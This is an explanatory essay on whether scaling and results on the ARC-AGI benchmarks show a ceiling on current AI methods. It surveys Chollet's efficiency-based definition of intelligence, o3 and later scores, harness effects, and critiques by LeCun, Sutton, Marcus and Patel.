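# Do scaling curves and the ARC benchmarks show a ceiling on current AI methods?

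## What scaling, ARC and a "ceiling" mean

Scaling means making a neural network larger and training it more to improve its performance. It was the main route to better language models between 2019 and 2024, and researchers disagree about how much it can achieve. Some think a bigger network improves only at the kinds of task already in its training data. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a series of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is a well-known attempt to test this. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help little. AI systems did badly on the first ARC test for five years. Between late 2024 and late 2026, they reached high scores on it and on both of its successors. Whether those scores settle the argument depends a good deal on what counts as a "current method" and a "ceiling".

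### Pretraining and what scaling enlarges

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network a stretch of them. The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss slightly, makes the adjustments, and moves on to the next stretch of text. A large training run covers trillions of tokens.

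Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the network. But a network whose parameters encode some chemistry will have a lower loss on a chemistry textbook, so training updates tend to push the parameters toward encoding it.

Scaling up pretraining means using more parameters, data and computation. Computation is roughly proportional to the product of the other two, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need about a hundred times the computation. The loss falls so regularly as these quantities grow that researchers can fit a curve to it, usually a power law, and use this scaling curve to predict the loss of a larger run. Developers could keep lowering the loss this way without a new kind of network. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more data and computation alone kept raising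 benchmark scores in the years that followed.

Here, a base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained to reason at length before it answers. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, was also tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but for the scaling dispute it counts as a base model.

### Reasoning training and test-time compute

A base model uses about the same amount of computation on each token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. In 2022 researchers found that models gave better answers when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation per question and a place to store partial results.

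From 2024 developers trained models to do this well. In reasoning training, a model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an algebra exercise or a program that must pass a set of tests. The computer marks each attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this type, and the company announced its successor, o3, that December. The method suits mathematics and programming much better than fields that lack checkable answers.

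Reasoning models also added a second stage at which to use more computation, after training. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. A user can increase it by letting the model write for longer, or by having it attempt the same problem many times and combining the attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop and which now runs the tests, evaluated o3 with 6 attempts per puzzle and again with 1,024. Test-time compute leaves the model's weights fixed, whereas test-time training, a method popular among entrants to the ARC competitions, briefly adjusts them on the examples in the puzzle being solved.

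Since 2024, "more scale" might mean a bigger pretraining run, longer reasoning training, or more computation per question. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international assessment of the field, developers increasingly get their improvements from work done after pretraining.

### An ARC puzzle, worked through

Chollet devised ARC while he was a researcher at Google. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a test-taker acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of that efficiency, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to do almost any one task well.

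An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and one more input grid without its output. The same hidden rule turns input into output in every pair. The test-taker has to infer the rule and build the missing output grid from scratch. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*), and test-takers get two attempts (Epoch AI, *ARC-AGI-2*).

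ARC Prize's web page *ARC-AGI-1* shows a sample puzzle whose grids are all 7 by 7 and mostly blank. In the first pair, the input contains two light-blue shapes, each a two-by-two square with one cell missing. The output is identical except that the missing cell of each square is filled in dark blue. geometor's *001 • Response*, part of an online log of a model's attempt, reproduces this pair.

A test-taker might already guess the rule, but other guesses fit too. In both shapes the missing cell is in the upper row or the lower left, so its position might matter. The second pair, in geometor's *002 • Response* (2024), removes most of the doubt. It has three L shapes, turned in different directions, and the dark-blue cell again completes each square. So the rule is to find each L and fill in its missing corner with dark blue. The test grid has four L shapes. Below, 8 stands for light blue, 1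 for dark blue and a dot for a blank cell.

```
Test input         Correct answer
. . . . . 8 8      . . . . . 8 8
8 8 . . . . 8      8 8 . . . 1 8
8 . . . . . .      8 1 . . . . .
. . . 8 . . .      . . . 8 1 . .
. . . 8 8 . .      . . . 8 8 . .
. 8 . . . . .      1 8 . . . . .
8 8 . . . . .      8 8 . . . . .
```

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early reasoning model, failed this puzzle in December 2024. geometor's *004 • Response* (2024) records an answer with one gap filled correctly, three left blank, and a stray dark-blue cell next to one of the shapes. The rule in the model's written reasoning was close. It called for a blank cell with exactly two light-blue neighbours that share an edge with each other, which is impossible on a square grid. The rule would have been correct if it had required the two neighbours to touch diagonally.

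The puzzle requires only some notion of an object, a square and a gap. Chollet restricted ARC to such core knowledge priors, the basic ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry that people have from birth or acquire very early. A puzzle that depended on English words would favour language models, which have been trained on more English than any person has read.

There are now three versions, all with "AGI" in the name for artificial general intelligence:

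- **ARC-AGI-1** (2019) asks for the rule behind a few pairs of grids, and the rule is usually a simple one.
- **ARC-AGI-2** (March 2025) keeps the format, but its tasks combine rules that interact, rules that change with context, or shapes that stand for something else.
- **ARC-AGI-3** (March 2026) replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so that the player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and is scored on how few actions this takes compared with people.

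People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2, by the figures in *ARC-AGI-3*.

### What counts as a "current method"

When people say that current methods can or cannot do something, they may mean pretraining alone, that is, what happens if developers train a larger base model on more data and change nothing else. This was the natural reading until 2024, and many of the best-known sceptical arguments date from that period.

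A broader reading includes reasoning training and test-time compute. Every leading commercial model in late 2026 uses both, so a claim about pretraining alone no longer describes any of them.

The broadest reading includes both the model and its harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness can also supply tools, such as a place to run code, and can greatly affect results without changing the model's weights. In the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up of July 2026, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored about three times as high on the public games when the company's staff kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of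 dropping it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a more elaborate harness in which the model writes out each game's mechanics as a program, checks the program against past moves, and plans with it. It is debatable whether to credit such a result to the model or to the people who designed the harness, and the question gets harder to answer as a harness becomes more specific to one test.

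The boundaries between these readings also change over time. Chain-of-thought began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, as *ARC-AGI-3* points out, and was later built into o1. Some of what harnesses now do will probably be built into models too.

### What counts as a "ceiling"

"Ceiling" has two meanings, and they call for different evidence. A hard ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of scale would exceed. Researchers can't observe one directly. They can observe that a score stays flat over the range of scale they have tried, but they then have to argue that it would stay flat beyond that range. A cost ceiling is a level beyond which further gains are possible but cost more than they are worth. That level depends on prices and on the value of the task, both of which can change, so a claim about a cost ceiling needs a date.

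The evidence supports a sceptic who said in the summer of 2024 that current methods had hit a ceiling on ARC-AGI-1, if they meant pretraining alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that base models grew by a factor of 50,000 over ARC-AGI-1's first five years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Base models were still doing poorly on the test in March 2026. These results don't prove a hard ceiling, but they show little improvement despite a very large increase in scale.

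If the sceptic meant to include reasoning training and test-time compute, the claim was wrong within months. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, unpublished tasks that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models through their online interfaces. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Some of the jump may reflect familiarity with the format, though it is hard to believe that all of it does.

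For a while, the same sceptic could still have claimed to be right about cost. With about 172 times the computation, o3's score rose by another 12 points, to 87.5%. At list prices, that raised the cost from about $27 a puzzle to about $4,560, when a person would do one for roughly $5. That is around five points for each tenfold increase in computation. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, but if it had continued, the remaining 12.5 points would have cost on the order of $1 million a puzzle. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) found that a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did slightly better than o3's best for about $12 a task, although the paper attributes much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

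Sceptics and optimists can agree about what happened with o3 and still disagree about whether to call it a new method or an extension of existing ones. This ambiguity runs through the whole debate. A sceptic can say that o3 proved the point, since it took a new idea and not just a bigger GPT-4. ARC Prize read the result that way. An optimist can reply that reinforcement learning on written reasoning was an obvious next step with the same kind of network, and that it improves with scale like everything before it.

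The remaining dispute is whether today's methods, broadly defined, can produce systems that learn new skills as people do, or only systems that do well where developers have supplied enough data and a way to check answers. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation have defended the second view, while crediting recent models with real progress. Other sceptics think a particular ingredient is missing or unproven. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for explicit symbolic models of the world, found signs of them in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust they are. Researchers who disagree with the sceptics see no ceiling in sight, and point to how quickly models have beaten tests designed to expose one.

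## Chollet's argument that scale buys skill, not intelligence

François Chollet made the best-known case against relying on scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the year before GPT-3. He took most of his examples from game-playing programs, then the field's most prominent systems, and wrote little about language models. He later applied the same reasoning to pretraining, the method it fits best. Reasoning models did not exist in 2019, and his view of what they can do has changed since they arrived.

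### From skill to the ability to learn

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because they must have used some general ability to learn the game. Chollet pointed out that this inference fails for a machine, whose developers can give it the same skill in other ways. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Its engineers had learned how to build a chess program but little about thinking, and neither the program nor the method was much use beyond similar board games.

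Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by writing knowledge of the task into the system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of more than 100 characters. Chollet took this as a sign that the system had practised one game very densely without becoming good at learning games.

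A score on a known task reflects the system's prior knowledge, how much it practised, and how well it turns both into competence at something new. Only the last is intelligence in Chollet's sense, so a test of intelligence has to control for the other two and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

This argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that more data can raise a score without improving the ability to generalise. To conclude that scale improves only skill, Chollet also had to show that more data never improves that ability, and for this he relied on an account of how neural networks work.

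### Intelligence as efficiency

Suppose two learners start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks they didn't know in advance. By Chollet's definition, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

To make this exact, Chollet borrowed from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a program by the length of the shortest description that would produce it. Write H(S) for that length, and H(S | X) for the length when X is available to work from. If X already contains most of S, then H(S | X) is small. Now let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough, L the learner before any training, and T the shortest program that gets every training example right. The definition uses three quantities:

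```
Priors                     P = [ H(S) - H(S | L) ] / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty  G = H(S | T, L) / H(S)

Experience                 E = the sum, over all training steps, of
                               [ H(S | learner now)
                                 - H(S | learner now, new data) ] / H(S)
```

P is the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. G is the share still missing after combining that starting knowledge with the simplest program that fits the training examples. E is the total relevant information in the examples, counting only what is new to the learner when it sees each one. If the learner fails to absorb an example, that example counts again the next time it appears.

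The learner's score on one task is then roughly

```
value of the task  x  skill reached  x  G / (P + E)
```

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, which lowers the score of a learner that succeeds only some of the time.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task. Both start with 20% of the solution, so P is 0.2. Ten examples each supply another 5%, which leaves 30% for the learner to work out, so G is 0.3. The first learner masters the task after seeing each example once. Its E is 0.5 and its ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The second needs to see each example ten times. If each showing gives it as much new information as the first, its E is 5 and its ratio is 0.3 / 5.2, or about 0.06. The two learners would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but the first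 scores about seven times higher on Chollet's measure. A third system, whose developer had typed in the solution, would have a P of 1 and a G of 0, so it would score zero however well it did the task.

G is the least intuitive of the three. Chollet's illustration has a learner see two labelled numbers: −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". Then −0.1 comes along, and the right answer is "yes". The short rule fails, while a longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The simplest summary of past cases can throw away information that later cases need. This is why he wrote that intelligence "is not curve-fitting": a system that always settles for the simplest fit does well only where G is zero. (It's a slightly awkward example for him, since the program that wins is a lookup table, his usual picture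 of a system that generalises poorly.)

The range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, matters because he doesn't believe intelligence can extend to every task. For example, people can find near-optimal short routes between a modest number of points on a map, apparently by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore limited his scope to tasks that people can learn, and admitted that the value placed on each task is subjective.

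ARC Prize currently defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do, which follows from Chollet's argument. It rejects the common alternative, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, because developers might build one by adding skill at one job after another, without making it learn efficiently.

### Curve-fitting and program-building

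In 2019, Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of the time worked much like a lookup table that stores situations along with the right response to each. Given a new situation, the table returns the response stored for the most similar one. Adding entries lets the table handle more situations, but it doesn't let it handle situations that are further from its entries. Similarly, training by gradient descent bends a very flexible curve until it passes close to the examples, and the network then answers new questions by reading values off the curve. This works well between examples that are close together, but poorly far from any example.

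An ARC puzzle is meant to be far from anything the solver has seen before. In the earlier puzzle about filling in the corners of L shapes, every idea is familiar, but the combination may be new. Averaging old rules would not produce that combination, so the solver has to put together a short procedure for this puzzle alone. In a December 2024 post for ARC Prize, Chollet wrote that coping with novelty requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for each new task. He wrote that language models had more than enough reusable functions but had long lacked the ability to recombine them in this way.

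The distinction between fitting a curve and building a program is less sharp than it sounds. A network with many layers computes in steps, and it may interpolate between abstract procedures as well as surface patterns. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch only on ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation. Gradient descent did all the learning, from very little data, though Vakde notes that every concept in those test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Chollet's 2019 claim was about the evidence at the time, and he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly in the future.

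### The prediction and the remedy

If the argument was right, no amount of ordinary training should solve ARC. Chollet wrote that the test did not appear approachable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. He also predicted that a system that solved ARC at human level would let people program computers by showing them a handful of examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called these hopes "highly speculative" and compared them to the mistaken belief in the 1970s that progress in chess would bring progress in thinking generally. He was concerned that ARC might contain shortcuts.

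The first prediction held up well for base models, whose scores stayed low through 2024. The worry about shortcuts was also justified. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize had concluded that brute-force methods could solve a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and that those tasks were of little use for measuring general intelligence.

Chollet's remedy was program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. Researchers would first write a small programming language whose building blocks, such as finding an object or reflecting a shape, express the core knowledge priors. For each puzzle, the system would generate candidate programs from these blocks and keep the ones that reproduce the example pairs. It would rank those by simplicity or by a learned estimate of which programs are likely, and run the best few on the test grid.

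The obstacle is the number of candidates. With 100 building blocks, there are ten billion possible five-step programs. A network trained with deep learning could narrow the search by supplying hunches, much as a person glancing at a puzzle might suspect that it involves symmetry. In his later talks, Chollet's main proposal was to combine networks for intuition with explicit programs for reasoning, and in early 2025 he started a company to pursue it.

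A small 2026 experiment gives Chollet's remedy some support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program searcher with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation at $0.000035 a task. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the pair did better than either alone. But pooling two solvers' answers is a weaker arrangement than having one steer the other, so this tests only part of what Chollet proposed.

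### How Chollet's position moved

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that existing methods had reached a plateau. He doubted that language models alone would solve ARC, but he called it an empirical question.

OpenAI's o3 supplied an answer six months later. Chollet wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model could, and that OpenAI's o series had added the missing ability to recombine.

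In a post for ARC Prize, Chollet offered a guess about o3 that fitted his theory, which was that the model was carrying out a "deep learning-guided program search". The programs would be chains of thought written in ordinary language, and the base model would guide the choice of which ones to try. That would explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. The process reminded the programmer Simon Willison of a brute-force chess computer.

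People closer to the work disagreed with Chollet. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and o3 as a continuation of the same approach. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also thought that both could be a single language model writing out its answer, with no separate search. Chollet had labelled his own account speculation, and McAleese was in a better position to know how the models worked.

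If McAleese is right, a network trained by gradient descent learned to propose and test ideas in writing, without engineers building a search procedure around it. That could still be called program search, but then the need for program search is no longer a reason to expect more training of the same kind to fail. The claim that ARC requires program search also risks being circular, because no result could refute it if every system that does well on ARC counts as a program searcher.

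In 2025 Chollet narrowed his criticism to pretraining. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* covers a talk in which he said that simply scaling up models had run its course, and that the field had confused memorised skill with intelligence. He credited the progress since 2024 to what he called test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its behaviour to suit the problem it is given (The Decoder). The abstract of his workshop talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." It then calls for tests of how efficiently AI systems infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and acquire skills. By then he was using "scale" to mean larger pretraining runs, and a supporter of reasoning training could agree with most of his criticism.

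The ARC Prize Foundation was even more positive about reasoning models. In its 2025 contest results, ARC Prize (2025) ranked them with the invention of language models, but maintained that AGI still needed new ideas. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identified the "refinement loop" as the theme of that year's entries. Such a system drafts a solution to one puzzle, then repeatedly revises it using feedback. This is close to the program search of 2019, but neural networks do far more of the work.

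Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. At the launch, Chollet argued that training a system for a great many tasks does not make it general, The Decoder reports. A general system, in his view, solves any new task on its own, without special preparation or hand-written prompts, as ordinary people do. He saw only two consistent positions: either AGI is possible and will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, or AI is an automation tool that will always need people to step in for each new task. He left out a third possibility, that AI will need such help less and less often, which is arguably what happened in the following months.

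He was also suspicious of the scores on the previous test. According to a passage reposted that month in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet estimated that OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation in 2025 on training for ARC-AGI-2, using extra puzzles generated from the public ones. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". The report is second-hand and the sum is his guess, but his complaint is the same as in 2019, that enough practice material can produce a high score even on a test designed to prevent it.

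All these remarks predate the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and later models did better. The organisers responded in December with plans for ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which will test for an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). This is the foundation's position and may not match Chollet's in every detail. But invention is a different target from learning efficiency, since a person can learn new games quickly without ever inventing anything.

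Chollet has kept the same definition of intelligence but changed his account of which systems fall short of it. In 2019 he argued that deep learning in general did. By 2025 he applied the criticism to pretraining alone, and by 2026 to any system that people must prepare for each new task.

### Objections

One objection to Chollet's argument is that people also bring a lot of experience to an ARC puzzle. Evolution has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, and an adult has spent decades looking at objects, so pretraining may only do for a model what evolution and childhood did for us. Chollet anticipated the point about evolution. Natural selection encodes information in genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a long time and affect survival. Humans therefore can't have inherited a vast store of specifically human knowledge, and what they did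 inherit is ancient and largely shared with other primates. This reply is persuasive about evolution, but childhood experience is harder to set aside, because ARC is fair only if its puzzles need nothing beyond core knowledge, and Chollet listed doubts about that among the test's weaknesses.

Chollet's definition can also be used to defend pretraining. He separates knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from built-in assumptions about how to learn, which he says *are* intelligence. If pretraining gives a model better ways of learning as well as more facts, the improvement in learning should count in the model's favour. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective. P also includes only information relevant to the task, so a model trained on a million novels is penalised almost nothing for them on a grid puzzle. Whether pretraining counts against a model on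 ARC therefore depends on how much of the training data resembles ARC, which can't be determined from the definition.

Another complaint is that nobody can calculate the quantities in the formula. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output, and even estimating P for a large language model would be very hard. Chollet suggested computable approximations, and he presented his definition as a guide for research and one of many valid definitions. Because measuring priors fully would be impractical, he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

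That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it creates a problem for ARC. A person and a model pretrained on much of the internet have very different priors, so by Chollet's own rule their ARC scores don't compare their intelligence. The original human baseline was also weak, since it came from three people with high IQs and each task had been solved by at least one of them. ARC-AGI-3 is an improvement because its count of a player's actions is a rough stand-in for experience (E), although priors (P) remain unmeasured. Chollet had proposed a similar measure in 2019, which would score test-takers on how much feedback they need.

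The objection that matters most in practice is that efficiency may not matter. A firm that wants its accounts done has no reason to care how many examples the software needed, and if developers can achieve skill at every task worth doing by adding data, slow learning only raises their costs. Chollet granted that adding data is a fair strategy when the goal is skill at a known task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* responds that true intelligence includes solving problems efficiently, which follows from its definition but gives the firm no reason to care. Chollet's better reply is that developers can't collect data on situations nobody foresaw. He cited self-driving car research in which 30 million training examples were too few for a network to learn to drive by plain supervised training.

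How strong that reply is depends on who prepares the system. Chollet noted that one can treat a system's developers as part of the system, which then gets credit for what they add. If AI models come to write their own practice tasks, gather their own data and train their successors, the whole operation could acquire new skills with little human help, even though each model learns inefficiently. It would still be at a disadvantage where practice is slow or dangerous. Chollet remarked that learning from little information often saves energy and avoids risk as well.

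Skill is easiest to gain in domains where answers can be verified, and AI's gains there have become impressive. In Faisal's account, the organisers of ARC Prize say that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, citing the 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The foundation's page on the ARC-AGI series still includes the line that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery." That claim is hard to defend after those proofs, unless "open-ended" means choosing the problem as well as solving it.

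## Other arguments that something besides scale is missing

Chollet argues that today's systems learn inefficiently. Other critics of scaling focus on what a system learns from, how it represents what it knows, or whether it keeps learning after release. They disagree about how much has to change. Yann LeCun wants to build AI around something other than language models, while Demis Hassabis thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be enough.

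### LeCun: learning to predict the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop "world models", systems that predict what will happen in the physical world.

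His latest statement is in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from the end of November. He said that training on written data alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and supported this with a calculation similar to one he has used in talks for years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which makes about 10^14 bytes of visual data. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which is a large part of everything people have written.

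But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is condensed. LeCun replies that a learner needs this redundancy, because it can only discover regularities in data that has them. But people born blind develop normal intelligence without any visual data, although they do have touch, hearing and a body to move. The calculation shows that text leaves out a huge source of data, but not that a system needs that source.

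LeCun's better evidence comes from robots and cars. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said language models get excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Most events in the physical world are much harder to predict than language.

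His proposed solution is to stop predicting every detail. A system that tries to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, wastes most of its effort on things like the flutter of leaves. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next frame:

```
summary of the present    s  = Encoder(frame now)
predicted next summary    s' = Predictor(s, action)
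training error               = distance between s' and Encoder(next frame)
```

The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, because keeping it doesn't reduce the training error. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks one whose predicted result is close to its goal. The main technical danger is that the encoder gives every frame the same summary. Its predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless, so researchers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

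The approach is still unproven. In papers released in late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun gave theoretical support for the JEPA training target but found that current world models were still brittle, Tech Times reports.

If a robot controlled by a language model learned an unfamiliar household job in an afternoon, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence against it, because the player has to work out what its own actions do. But those games take place on small grids with tidy rules, so they are more like the predictable tasks he already concedes. His November claim is also narrower than it may sound, because developers now train leading models on images as well as text.

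### Sutton: learning from experience instead of imitation

Supporters of scaling like to cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay in which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many were therefore surprised when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were going in the wrong direction.

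Sutton objected that a language model learns to predict what a person would write next, not what will happen in the world, and that this doesn't give it a goal. In his view, without a goal, no action is better or worse than another, and a model in use has nothing to learn from when events turn out differently than it expected. Animals, by contrast, learn by acting and seeing what happens. He saw the models' dependence on human text as a form of the built-in human knowledge he had warned about in "The Bitter Lesson."

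He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, described an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agents would learn from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. For example, a health assistant might be rewarded when a user's sleep or heart rate improves, rather than when a human grader likes its advice.

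This is mainly an argument against pretraining. Reasoning training gives a model a goal and a way of being wrong, and Sutton allowed that a system working on mathematics can have a real goal, which is to find the proof. His remaining objections to current practice are that people choose the training tasks and that models stop learning when they are released.

It's unclear how much it hurts a system to start by imitating people. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without using any. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in a perfect simulator. An agent learning to do office work has no equivalent, and without pretraining it may not be competent enough to get any useful experience. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those built on human text. It would count against his prediction if pretrained systems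 kept or extended their lead as developers gave both kinds more computation and experience.

### Marcus: symbols and explicit models

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and variables as an ordinary computer program does. Since the late 1990s, he has used the example of a small network trained to copy binary numbers, but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. When given 1111, a person would answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. This is because each output digit has its own connections, and the last digit was always 0 in training. The rule "output = x" would copy 1111 correctly because it works for any value of x. Modern Transformers avoid this particular failure by reusing the same weights at every position, but Marcus thinks the general problem with unfamiliar cases remains.

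In the 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus argued that neural networks and symbolic AI have complementary strengths, and that OpenAI and xAI had started combining them without saying so. For instance, a model that writes and runs Python code is using a symbolic tool. That December he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, useful but unlikely ever to bring the revolution their developers promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and maintain that large models still struggle to reason reliably with symbols.

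GPT-6 Astra gave Marcus his most interesting evidence so far. While playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model wrote itself a compact shorthand that recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models, but he described his whole assessment as very tentative. He suspected that the model would do best in verifiable domains and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and he complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how it works.

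Astra's notes suggest that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems, which supports Marcus. But they count against the stronger view that engineers must build a separate symbolic system, since a neural network learned to write the notation and a harness stored it. If this counts as neurosymbolic AI, that label gives no reason to expect scaling to fail, and neither does calling o3 a program searcher.

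Marcus's doubt about robustness is easier to test. He would be wrong if models kept accurate notes of this kind through weeks of messy work whose answers no computer can check. He has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten difficult tasks, and as far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had done any of them.

### Patel: a worker who never learns the job

Patel's argument depends less on any theory of intelligence. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out good clips. Their work was mediocre, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve, whereas a human assistant would have after a few weeks of feedback. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

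He develops the point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that new employees aren't worth their pay for the first six months because they haven't learned how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. Developers can't put all this into a model beforehand, since it differs between workplaces. So a model that doesn't learn on the job can't replace an experienced worker, even if it is better than any new recruit on the first day.

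AI companies hope to get around this by training models on millions of checkable tasks. Patel thinks a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it from the same starting point. Programming is ideal for this. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout, which he thinks helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software. Developers can build imitation websites. They can't easily build an imitation election or court case, where the result may take months and nobody can rerun events to see which decision mattered. In Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the complaint is that companies are paying to teach models particular skills, such as financial modelling in Excel, which would make little sense if a human-like learner were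 close. (It might still make sense commercially, if customers will pay for those skills in the meantime.)

#### Could a long memory be enough?
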